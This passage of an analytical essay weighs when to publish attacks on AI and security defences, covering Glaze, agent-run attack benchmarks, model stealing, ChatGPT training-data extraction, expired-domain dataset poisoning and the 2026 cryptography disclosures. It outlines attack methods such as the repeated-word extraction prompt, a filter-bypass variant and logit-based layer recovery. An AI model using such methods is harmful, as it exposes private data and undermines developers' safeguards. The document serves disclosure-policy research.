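Artists also have little information for deciding whether to trust the tool. Hönig and colleagues found that protection varied widely between artists, and none of the tools they studied lets artists check how vulnerable they are. Over 95% of the artists in Shan and colleagues' survey posted work online, and 53% of those expected to post less or take work down because of AI mimicry. Some of them may have kept posting because they trusted Glaze. Many people could be affected, since the LightShed project's website lists over 8.8 million downloads of Glaze and NightShade, though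 one person may account for several.

The Glaze team warns users that the protection isn't permanent, but a cartoonist can't tell from a general warning whether cartoons are especially at risk. After Hönig's group shared its attack, the Glaze team reported that the attack's effects tended to be stronger on pictures with clear colours and smooth surfaces, and on styles that image models already know well, such as cartoons. Artists got that advice because outsiders had managed to attack the tool without its code.

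The exchange between the two groups also shows that a fair test can depend on having the original code. The Glaze team first tested its own version of the attack. When Hönig's group sent the original code, the team found that it produced better pictures and added the new results to its response. The first test had understated the attack, and an outsider's rebuilt copy of a defence can misrepresent it in the same way.

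A developer could reduce the risk to users without publishing anything by letting a few independent attackers read the code in confidence. They could look for mistakes that can't be seen without the code, and anyone trying to copy the defence would learn very little. Users would still have to trust the developer's choice of attackers, and a few people might miss mistakes that a larger group would find.

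### What cheap automated attacks do to secrecy

The calculation counts hours of skilled work, and AI agents are making that work cheaper. The clearest measurements for AI defences come from AutoAdvExBench, in which Carlini and colleagues asked agents to break image-classifier defences without human help. An agent received the defence's source code, a working version to run and 1,000 images to alter. It succeeded if its alterations cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half the normal level.

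The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from real research papers and 24 exercise-style ones, which Google researchers had rewritten as clearly as possible for a self-study course. In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real defences. In the conference version that July, Carlini and colleagues reported that their strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercise-style ones.

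The March agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At that price, even with a success rate of 37%, an attacker can afford to run them against every defence and keep the attacks that work.

Much of the difficulty in breaking the defences came from their untidy, outdated code. In the March tests, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version didn't have. This kind of accidental obscurity is unlikely to keep protecting defences as agents get better at programming.

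One result supports keeping code private even when the method is public, as Glaze does. For the agents, at least, having the research paper as well as the code didn't improve results and sometimes made them worse. Carlini and colleagues think the agents usually got stuck before the paper's explanation could have helped.

Every agent in AutoAdvExBench had the code, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much harder a closed defence would have been to break. A test on ordinary software gives a rough idea. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the security firm XBOW compared two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and the older Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus, and 55% fewer when it also had the source code. Access to the code helped, but the newer model achieved most of the improvement without it.

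Agents have become much more capable since the 2025 benchmark. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that no model could complete its expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. These exercises test separate skills rather than a whole attack, and they don't involve AI defences.

Breaking language-model defences used to depend largely on human expertise. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues wrote that simple programs had long been better than people at breaking image defences, but that experts still routinely got past language-model defences where automated attacks had failed. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote new attack programs and outperformed more than 30 earlier automated methods, including on a downloadable safety filter from OpenAI. These attacks need access to the model's internals, so a company that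 keeps its filter on its own servers would prevent attackers from running them directly on it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents cut the effort needed for every attack to a tenth. Breaking the open tool now takes the equivalent of two hours, and breaking the closed one takes 20. Secrecy still multiplies the effort by ten, but the forger who would spend up to 50 hours to copy one artist's style will now attack either tool. If agents were much better with code than without it, the open tool might fall to two hours while the closed one stayed at 200, and secrecy would matter more than before. XBOW's result suggests that having the code helps agents less than that, but it comes from one company's test of a different kind of software.

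Glaze is also in a weaker position than a bank or a chatbot company. Its downloadable program contains the method in compiled form, which a capable enough agent could try to reconstruct. An attacker can also run the program thousands of times on a private computer without the Glaze team noticing, whereas a company that runs its own filter can spot large numbers of automated attempts and block the accounts behind them.

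## The case for publishing attacks, and when

Keeping a defence's code private doesn't stop people from finding attacks on it, and an honest person who finds one has to decide whether and when to publish it. Carlini set out the fullest argument for publishing in *Why I attack*, which he wrote in June 2024 after Ben Zhao, whose group makes Glaze, questioned his motives. Carlini thinks researchers should publish attacks because nobody can fix a flaw they don't know about, and because the next person to find it may quietly exploit it. When to publish depends mainly on whether anyone can still prevent the harm.

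### How patchability sets the timing

Carlini calls a flaw patchable if the people who built the system can fix it and the fix prevents later exploitation. When a flaw is patchable, he tells them first and gives them time to fix it.

At the other extreme, Carlini imagines someone breaking AES or RSA, two encryption methods used across the internet. Developers could move to a new method, but anyone who had already downloaded files encrypted with the old one could now read them. Waiting would only let more people encrypt data with a broken method, so he would publish quickly, perhaps after warning the most prominent targets. (By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography now in use in December 2026 but withheld the methods.) Carlini accepts that other considerations can outweigh patchability, for instance if publishing an exploit would get somebody killed.

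Publishing an attack can be useful even after the flaws it exploits are fixed. In the early 2010s, Carlini found and reported about a hundred flaws in web applications but never wrote about most of them, because each was a familiar mistake with nothing new to teach. His first research paper showed that over half of the Chrome browser extensions in the study were open to attack. He and his co-author let the developers fix those flaws, then published because other developers were likely to make the same mistakes. He follows the same practice with any new class of flaw.

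Carlini kept quiet about the Berkeley enrolment flaw for four years. His silence fits the rule, though it relied on nobody else finding the flaw. It was a chain of ordinary web bugs that, combined with a flaw in the university's email program, would have let him withdraw every student who opened a message. The bugs were patchable in principle, but a fix would have been slow. Publicity wouldn't have kept anyone out of danger, since students had to use the system and no other university was likely to copy it. Carlini doesn't say whether he told the university privately.

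### Poisoning datasets through expired domains

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. If a listed domain expires, a stranger can buy it and serve different pictures. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets. Earlier research had found that share large enough for some poisoning attacks. The group also bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, served no pictures and logged the requests to see whether people still downloaded these old datasets. In six months it counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

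The group told the maintainers of all ten datasets and suggested adding a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes. Six datasets adopted hashes, and the group added optional hash checking to the most popular download tool. It also warned researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, about a related flaw. Wikipedia releases copies of the whole encyclopedia on a predictable schedule, so a vandal could edit a page just before it was copied, leaving moderators too little time to undo the change. The Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the flaw before the paper came out.

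Carlini still wanted to publish the paper so that people would know of the risk as early as possible. But the field learned less from it than he might have hoped. He and his colleagues later checked three large datasets released after the first version of the paper, and none had hashes.

### Stealing part of a language model

A language model gives every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. The final layer computes these scores from a much shorter internal list of numbers:

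$$z = W\,g(p)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $g(p)$ is the internal list of $h$ numbers, $z$ is the list of $l$ scores, and $W$ is a table of $l \times h$ learned weights. Since $h$ is much smaller than $l$, the scores can vary in only $h$ independent ways. Someone who collects enough of these lists of scores can work out $h$, a clue to the size of the whole model, and then recover $W$ up to a change of coordinates.

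In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered this layer from two older OpenAI models for under $20. They estimated that recovering it from gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, would cost under $2,000. OpenAI gave them permission beforehand and confirmed the results. They withheld the value of $h$ for gpt-3.5-turbo at OpenAI's request, and they deleted the data afterwards.

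The team published a timeline in a post with the same title as its paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). It had known the method since 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when it realised that some companies' APIs (the interfaces through which other programs query a model) exposed enough information. It built a working attack in November. In December it warned every provider it knew to be vulnerable, along with several that weren't, in case a variant worked on them. Google changed its API after 90 days, and OpenAI changed its own on 3 March 2024. The first version of the paper is dated 11 March.

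### Extracting ChatGPT's training data

Language models memorise some of the text they learn from. ChatGPT seemed to reveal almost none of it until Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that asking it to repeat a word endlessly could make it start reciting training text (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*). They recovered over ten thousand passages for $200, and some of the output included real contact details.

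According to the team's post *Extracting training data from ChatGPT*, Milad Nasr noticed odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on something else. On 31 July the team realised the output was training data. It sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the usual 90-day disclosure period.

Carlini normally publishes extraction attacks as soon as he finds them, because the owner of a model that people have already downloaded can't recall the copies, and delay gives others time to train models on sensitive data. He made an exception for ChatGPT because OpenAI could change its API. But the ChatGPT paper also described extraction from downloadable models such as LLaMA and Falcon, so waiting for OpenAI delayed findings that, by his own rule, should have come out sooner. The team did send drafts to the creators of those models.

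### Comparing the harm of publishing and waiting

To make the rule easier to test, suppose $N$ people are already exposed to a flaw, and each day it exposes $a$ more people who would have stayed away if they had known about it. Assume that if the researcher publishes today, attackers harm all $N$ people and nobody else becomes exposed.

Now suppose the researcher tells the owner privately and publishes after $d$ days, by which time $N + ad$ people are exposed. Let $p$ be the chance that the owner fixes the flaw by then, and $r$ the chance on any given day that a hostile person discovers it independently. The secret survives the wait with probability $(1-r)^d$. If people escape harm only when the fix arrives and the secret holds, the expected number harmed is

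$$\text{publish today: } N \qquad\qquad \text{wait: } (N+ad)\,\big[1 - p(1-r)^d\big]$$

Waiting is therefore better when

$$p(1-r)^d > \frac{ad}{N+ad}$$

In words, the chance of a fix arriving in time must exceed the share of exposed people who joined during the wait.

The table shows the expected number of people harmed by a hypothetical flaw in an API with a million users and 1,000 new ones a day. The owner has a 70% chance of fixing the flaw within 30 days and a 90% chance within 90. All the inputs are invented.

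| Daily chance of hostile rediscovery | Publish today | Wait 30 days | Wait 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,000,000 | 351,000 | 271,000 |
| 2% | 1,000,000 | 637,000 | 931,000 |

Waiting is better than publishing immediately in every case here. When others are likely to rediscover the attack, the shorter wait does much better than the longer one, even though the owner is less likely to finish the fix before publication. This is essentially Project Zero's argument for cutting its deadlines.

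The calculation is different for protected data. Suppose 100,000 people have posted pictures with a protective perturbation and 500 more do so each day (these numbers are also invented). Nobody can repair the pictures already online, so $p$ is zero. Publishing the attack today exposes 100,000 people. Waiting 90 days exposes another 45,000 and does nothing to protect the first group. This is why Carlini puts Glaze at the unpatchable end.

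For the enrolment system, $a$ is zero because students had to use it even if they knew about the flaw. Staying silent is better than publishing without a fix, because publishing harms all of them, while silence harms them only if somebody else finds the flaw.

The calculation is crude. It can overstate the harm of publishing, because a company facing public attacks might patch within days, before attackers reach all its users. It also overstates the harm of waiting, because it treats a hostile discovery on the last day as just as bad as one on the first, and assumes that a single criminal could do as much damage as everyone who reads a published paper.

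### Many patches are partial

Most fixes fall between the two ends of Carlini's spectrum. *Extracting training data from ChatGPT* distinguishes an exploit, such as the repeated-word prompt, from the underlying vulnerability, which is that the model has memorised its training data. OpenAI could block the prompt fairly easily, but the memorised text stayed in the model.

The block was incomplete. When the paper came out, 404 Media tried the attack on ChatGPT and got a refusal (*Google researchers attack convinces ChatGPT to reveal its training data*), but The Decoder could still trigger the behaviour through the copy of the model on Microsoft's cloud service (*Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*). In January 2024, security engineers at Dropbox found that a small variation got past OpenAI's filter and also worked on GPT-4 (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024, *Bye Bye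 Bye*). They told OpenAI on 24 January and saw an improved filter on 29 January. OpenAI had asked for 90 days before publication but agreed to let them publish on 19 March.

The model-stealing fix was also incomplete. Google and OpenAI limited the use of two API features together, which made the attack about ten times more expensive but still possible. The change also broke some customers' software. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a customer who had relied on the combination asked for a workaround.

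Checking hashes has a drawback too, since it can reject harmless images. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded a 2018 dataset again in 2023, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Requiring a match would have discarded most of the dataset, even though most of the mismatched images had presumably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing.

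A partial patch weakens the case for waiting but doesn't necessarily overturn it. In the API example with a 0.2% rediscovery rate, if the fix prevents only half the harm, waiting 90 days leaves about 680,000 people harmed instead of 271,000, which is still fewer than a million.

Partial patches also strengthen the case for publishing afterwards. Breitenbach and Wood built on the published extraction attack, and OpenAI closed a gap that its own engineers had missed. Research on leaks through token scores has continued. Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that 20 scores from a single query reveal the number format a model uses internally. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the scores available through ordinary APIs can reveal details the user didn't ask about. The 2024 fix dealt with one such leak, and providers needed the published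 work to look for others.

### The attacker decides what counts as patchable

Under Carlini's rule, the person who found the attack usually judges whether anyone can fix the flaw, and may benefit from publishing early. The system's owner has the opposite incentive, because calling the flaw patchable gives them more time before publication.

Researchers can also disagree in good faith about whether a leak needs fixing. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues treated the one they found as a flaw to fix before publication. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same leak, but in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* they preferred to see it as a feature, because customers could use it to check whether a company had secretly changed its model. They argued that the benefits outweighed the harm to providers, and that companies didn't need to change their APIs.

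Disclosure habits also differ between fields. *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research* (Koch, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) found that 16 of 23 security papers reported telling the responsible party about a flaw, compared with 4 of 19 privacy papers. Koch and colleagues think the difference may be reasonable, because the reasons for reporting a security flaw don't always apply to a privacy violation. The samples are small, and some researchers may have reported flaws without mentioning it in the paper. Extracting training data belongs partly to both fields, so a researcher could find precedents both for reporting a flaw and for not reporting it.

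The best safeguard is to contact the owner even when a fix looks impossible. Carlini sent the Glaze team a draft so that it could check for errors, but he did not agree to wait for a patch. An owner who knows of a workable fix can then say so. This fails when the owner can't be reached. In the same essay, Carlini mentions a patchable flaw in Malaysia's immigration system that he had been keeping private for months because he couldn't find anyone to tell. His rule favours waiting for a patch but sets no limit on the wait when nobody is working on one.

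The temptation to rush may be smaller than it seems, at least for well-known researchers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues waited three months to publish and nearly lost credit for being first, but their paper still won a best-paper award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, according to Carlini's *List of Publications*. A doctoral student with only one result might find that risk harder to accept.

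### People whose data is already exposed

The calculation for protected pictures compared publishing today with publishing later. A critic could reply that the researcher also has the option of never publishing. An attack paper gives the method to many people who would never have found it, and those who have already posted their pictures can do little with the warning, so silence might serve them better.

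Suppose the researcher stays silent for 1,000 days while 500 people a day keep joining, so that 600,000 are eventually exposed. If a hostile person has a 0.1% chance of finding the attack each day, the chance that somebody finds it in that time is 63%, and the expected number harmed is about 379,000. That is far worse than the 100,000 harmed by publishing at once. With a 0.01% daily chance, the expected number falls to about 57,000, and silence comes out ahead. (These numbers are invented too.)

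Carlini answers that most of the damage has already happened once vulnerable data is public, because an attacker can store it and wait for a way to attack it. This is persuasive about determined attackers but less so about casual ones, who might never act without a published tool. Publishing an attack protects people whose data is not yet public, but it does some harm to those whose data already is. The case for publishing depends heavily on how soon somebody else would have found the attack.

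### How often do others find the same flaw?

The model-stealing case is the best evidence for rediscovery. Finlayson and colleagues posted their paper on 14 March 2024, three days after Carlini's team posted theirs (Carlini remembers it as the following week). Finlayson's team had collected their data from OpenAI's API between 1 and 19 February, while Carlini's team was still keeping quiet and OpenAI hadn't yet changed anything. They also published an estimate of the number OpenAI had asked Carlini's team to withhold. They measured about 4,600 and guessed that the true value was 4,096, since designers usually choose powers of two.

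The close timing of the two papers supports both parts of Carlini's approach, publishing the attack and warning companies first. Withholding the attack for good would have kept it secret for only a few extra days, and warning companies in December meant OpenAI had a fix in place 11 days before the second paper appeared. In their impact statement, Carlini and colleagues cite the rediscovery as a sign that malicious people would probably have found the flaw too.

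Rediscovery probably comes in bursts rather than at a steady rate, when something an attack needs becomes available to everyone at once. Carlini's team had known the method since 2020, and apparently nobody else published it for over three years. Then two groups reached it within months of each other, once companies offered the API features it required. Finlayson and colleagues were also extending a 2023 algorithm for recovering a model's full scores.

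The other two disclosures give weaker support. Nasr and colleagues report that several outsiders noticed ChatGPT's odd response to repetition in early August 2023, about a month after the team did, but didn't realise that the output was training data. Dropbox had found in April that repeated text could disrupt the model's responses, and described the problem publicly that summer. Yet Nasr's team estimated that people had spent over a billion hours with ChatGPT without anyone noticing that it leaked training data.

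Expired domains had been open to abuse for years, so Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues searched two datasets for signs of past attacks. In one, a single domain fitted the pattern, and it belonged to a reseller showing adverts. They found nothing malicious in a sample of domains from the other. Criminals had either missed an easy attack or hidden it well.

These cases can't be used to estimate reliably how often flaws are rediscovered. Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote all three papers, criminals who rediscover a flaw don't publish it, unlike honest researchers, and nobody keeps a record of flaws that only one person ever found.

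Secrecy can also fail because a patch may reveal the flaw it fixes, even when nobody explains the patch. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026) describes what can happen when one of several companies that share a flaw patches it first. Outsiders can study the patch and work out how to attack the rest, so all the parties agree to stay silent until a common date. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) recounts how Hyunwoo Kim told only a closed list of security engineers why a Linux patch mattered, but somebody else noticed the change, understood it and made the flaw public. A company that patches its own API can keep its code private, but customers can still notice a difference. The customer in the OpenAI forum noticed that one setting no longer affected the scores, and thought the company had made a change on 3 March.

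## The case for withholding or restricting attacks

Attackers and defenders can both read a published attack, but they may not be equally able to use it. Publication probably does more good than harm if a company can fix the flaw within a week, but if nobody can fix it, attackers learn a method that defenders can't yet stop. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) bases a systematic argument for caution on this difference.

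Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news, and described the staged release as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Critics also borrowed from computer security, arguing that malicious actors could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers had imported these ideas from software without checking that they fitted AI.

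### Who gains from a published attack

Publishing a paper does not help attackers who would have learned its contents anyway, by discovering the attack themselves or hearing about it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately do not extend this reasoning to cases where another research group would soon have published the same thing, because every group could use that excuse. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make.

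This affects how much we can conclude from the model-stealing case. Finlayson's team, who published the same attack three days after Carlini's, were academics facing the same choice, so by Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning only the chance that hostile people would discover the attack should count. But their rule is hard to apply in practice because no one makes decisions for the whole field. A researcher who withholds an attack protects people only until someone else publishes it, which in this case would have been three days.

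Attackers must also be able to use what they read. That depends on whether they understand the paper, how much work it leaves them to do, and whether they can use defensive knowledge for attacks, such as by studying a detector's design to learn how to evade it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the attack but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

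A warning is valuable to defenders when the flaw is one of many hidden ones, but redundant when the misuse is already obvious. Its benefit also depends on how many people start working on a fix and whether a good one exists. A fix is harder to find if the weakness is fundamental to the system, or if detecting an attack isn't enough to stop it. The fix also has to reach the people at risk. A website's owner can update it for everyone at once, but building managers have to replace door locks one at a time.

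The framework covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it. It leaves out the wider benefits of open science, so a paper could do net harm to security and still be worth publishing.

### Why software may be a poor guide

Software does well on most of these factors. Programmers can often write a patch in weeks, the patch usually removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. New flaws are also relatively easy to find, so attackers would probably discover them soon even if nobody published them.

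In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He wrote that there was no simple and fully effective countermeasure short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Blaze was following the customs of computer security, where flaws are cheaper to fix than they are in locks.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the lock problem, because it exploits social habits. They cite a case in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software might detect fake voices, but using it could mean monitoring private calls and wrongly flagging real people. Attackers can also train their systems against a detector. The developers of Grover, a model that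 writes fake news, found that once they had filtered out the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect.

The defenders are also often large technology companies with their own AI researchers, who might have found the same thing without the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software.

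Most of their examples concern people misusing a capable AI system, and the factors apply differently to attacks on defences. The road-sign classifier fits their argument well, since it has no complete patch. But defenders also need strong attacks to test their work. Many language models now run on their developers' servers, so a developer can change a filter for every user, as OpenAI did within five days of Dropbox's report. Developers can't fix downloaded models this way, so the case for withholding an attack on such a model seems stronger, provided that attackers wouldn't soon find the flaw themselves.

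### Would attackers have managed anyway?

Two master's students at Brown University, whose reasoning Shevlane and Dafoe criticised, built and released their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same, which would make partial publication pointless. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, also objected to OpenAI's delay of several months, since software researchers often wait about one month. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that the dangers of such models were a reason to make them more accessible, so that researchers could expose misuse and guard against it.

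The replication shows that withholding a model won't stop a capable team that has read the paper. It is weaker evidence about everyone else. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release by its most capable potential abusers, since a small-time fraudster needs help that a government may not. The students who did the replication also knew from the start that the method worked.

A later argument puts more of the burden of proof on those who favour restriction. According to Princeton Engineering, researchers who studied openly released AI models concluded that the right measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. For many threats, they found limited evidence of added risk. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework also discounts what attackers would have known anyway, but Shevlane and Dafoe offer no measurements. However,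 limited evidence of harm is weak reassurance if few people have looked for it, and some harms may appear only after the release.

### What partial publication gives up

A researcher can choose something between silence and full publication. In an example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people would misuse an attack if they could. Ten could discover it themselves, 90 more could rebuild it from a paper, 400 could run it if they had the code, and the remaining 500 would need a ready-made tool. The last column shows the case where AI agents now let 300 of the 400 who needed the code work from the paper alone.

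| What the researcher releases | People newly able to attack | With help from AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| A warning without the method | 0 | 0 |
| The paper | 90 | 390 |
| The paper and the code | 490 | 490 |
| A ready-made tool as well | 990 | 990 |

Withholding the code keeps 400 people out when agents aren't available, but only 100 when they are. Anand's half-hour exploit for React suggests that a good description of a flaw is getting closer to a working attack, at least in ordinary software.

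The most cautious way to publish a finding is to leave out the inputs that make the attack work, but readers then have to trust the researcher. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that, in cryptography, the amount of trust needed depends on the attack. If an attack recovers secret keys within hours, anyone who has the code can confirm it by running it. A theoretical speed-up is harder to check, and even a computer-checked proof needs experts to confirm that it proves the right statement. A researcher with a complete break could demonstrate it without revealing the method by signing a message that a sceptic chooses. Similarly, a researcher can demonstrate an attack on a chatbot privately to the company that makes it, but other companies can't use that demonstration to test their own models.

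Delaying the release of attack code gives defenders a head start, which helps only if they use the time. Gated release, in which researchers give code only to applicants they have checked, keeps it available for study. LightShed took this approach. However, it may favour applicants at well-known institutions over unknown people who would use the code just as responsibly, and one careless recipient can still leak the code.

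Telling all the affected companies first lets them prepare together, but it requires trusting more people to keep quiet. Anthropic took this route in November 2026 with results on lattices, a branch of mathematics behind several encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers, sending drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing. According to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, one person who claimed to have been briefed posted a scrambled version of a paper's title on 29 November, and somebody had unscrambled it by the next morning. Anthropic published that evening, and a panel of cryptographers found no threat to the standards then in use.

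The method apparently stayed secret, but rumours had been spreading for days. The researcher Elliot Glazer, whom thezvi quotes, blamed everyone who had kept the secret for unnecessary panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, thought commentators should have waited for the disclosure. Both complaints are fair, but only Anthropic could have shortened the wait. A short notice that the results didn't threaten systems in use might have prevented much of the alarm without revealing the method.

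### How researchers disclose attacks on language models

Kurakin and colleagues found that the code for most adaptive attacks on language-model safeguards is kept private. As a result, when a company announces an improved model, few people can check whether it resists last year's attacks. The fear of misuse behind this secrecy is reasonable, since an automated attack would be most useful to people who couldn't design one. But withholding the code can leave the public with a success rate for a model that is no longer in use and no easy way to measure the rate for newer models.

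Kurakin's group tested Gemini without its outer protections, so the published results are less useful for attacking the product, but also less informative about how safe its users are.

Competing companies can also give each other access. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes how the two companies tested each other's models in 2025. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 model was better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own. Customers can use such a comparison without seeing the prompts behind it. However, this kind of testing requires each company to let a rival publish unfavourable results about it, and a doctoral student cannot offer a company the same arrangement.

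### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, the newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

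This seems to contradict Carlini, whose example of a flaw to publish quickly was a break of AES or RSA, but he was imagining someone who could already read encrypted files. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the companies hadn't cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, most of the harm hasn't happened yet, and moving to new encryption methods could prevent some of it.

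Carlini's argument for speed also supports publishing a warning more strongly than publishing the attack itself. He wants people to stop using a broken system as soon as possible, and they can do that without knowing how the attack works. The labs gave such a warning, with advice about what to use instead. But it came late if VandeHei is right that private talks with the government had been going on since the summer. Meanwhile, organisations kept encrypting data with the affected encryption methods. Outsiders can't judge whether the wait was reasonable as long as the labs keep their timelines private.

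A warning can also help attackers by telling them that there is something to find. The earlier calculation can include this. Let $w$ be the share of would-be newcomers who heed the warning and stay away. The expected number of people harmed is then

$$\big(N+(1-w)\,ad\big)\,\big[1-p(1-r)^d\big]$$

In the API example with a 0.2% daily chance of hostile rediscovery, 90 days of silence resulted in harm to about 271,000 people. A warning that keeps away 80% of newcomers reduces that to about 253,000. If the warning also encourages enough attackers to double the daily chance to 0.4%, the number rises to about 379,000, which is worse than silence. But the API had a single owner who could repair it in private. A vast number of organisations have to do work to replace cryptography, and most won't hurry unless somebody tells them to.

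The labs explained their approach only briefly. They had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, and they pointed out that American labs aren't the only ones doing research. They also argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and moved their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also worry that China could steal the work and use it to make its own progress.

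#### What outsiders worked out, and what they couldn't

Withholding the algorithm's name may have achieved little. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes as well as protecting government systems, urged a faster move to post-quantum methods. That evening the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda published an analysis of which algorithms the guidance singled out. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), he inferred that the labs may have found a way to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Websites use these curves to agree on secret keys and sign messages. Bruce Schneier then reported hearing from a reliable source that one of them, P-256, was "broken", but noted that cryptographers use the word more loosely than most people do. The labs haven't confirmed any of this.

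If the guess is right, the name stayed secret for less than a day after the government issued its guidance, and a rival lab would now know where to direct its computing power. The method still seems to be secret. Meanwhile, ordinary operators had to plan around guesses. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to a rushed migration that costs more and takes important systems offline. He also believes the people who know the details have had to promise secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. If so, few independent experts are free to correct a rumour.

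Another problem with telling a government first is that an agency that breaks codes may prefer a flaw to stay open. Soghoian says that the US process for deciding whether to disclose flaws the government has found favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. There is no public evidence that the NSA knew of these weaknesses or used them, and it issued its public warning sooner than the companies expected. Still, a researcher who reports to one government relies on it to protect users in other countries too.

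Anthropic handled an earlier case differently. In July 2026 it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The first made HAWK's smallest version about 67 million times easier to crack, and HAWK's developers withdrew it from the US standards competition the next day (ITWeb, *The lock that will always be broken*). Publishing the attack therefore put no HAWK users at risk and kept others from adopting it. The two decisions together fit Carlini's rule better than the December decision does alone.

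#### Caution about disclosure without slower research

The day before the joint statement, Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, called careful disclosure essential for discoveries that threaten systems in use, especially when people need time to assess them and prepare (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She distinguished this from slowing the research itself. She argued that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting the field.

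The labs cited her argument, but it is less clear how they changed their research. VandeHei reports that the government asked them to pause this work and that it is uncertain whether all of them did. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes a report in The Information that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". But AFP took the joint statement to mean that testing was continuing (Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026)). Both could be true if the labs still test models before release but have stopped more open-ended work.

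Goldwasser's distinction is also hard to maintain. If discoveries can't be contained, a rival may find the same method while the labs are keeping it secret, so withholding it only gains time. And the open scrutiny she values can't begin until other cryptographers see the work. Her position therefore seems to require a date for publishing the method, or at least a condition such as the end of the migration, but the labs have announced neither.

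### What would show that restriction works

Supporters of restriction could test their case by measuring misuse. A company that hosts a model could count attempts to use an attack before the paper is published, after it is published, and after the code is released. Comparing attacks whose code was released immediately with similar ones whose code was released six months later would show whether the delay prevented misuse. The comparison would be fairest if researchers assigned the delay at random, since they now tend to withhold the attacks they consider most dangerous. The company's counts would still miss attacks on downloaded models, which run on private computers.

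Data on how soon attacks are rediscovered would show how long withholding them can protect people. Companies that receive confidential reports already know when a second person reports the same flaw, and they could publish the intervals without describing the flaws. Withholding an unfixable attack could protect people for a long time if the typical interval were two years, but if it were six weeks, the researcher would be giving up outside scrutiny for very little protection. The students replicated GPT-2 at most eight months after OpenAI announced it, but they had OpenAI's paper to work from. Second reports come mostly from honest people, so even good records would be only weak evidence of what criminals know.

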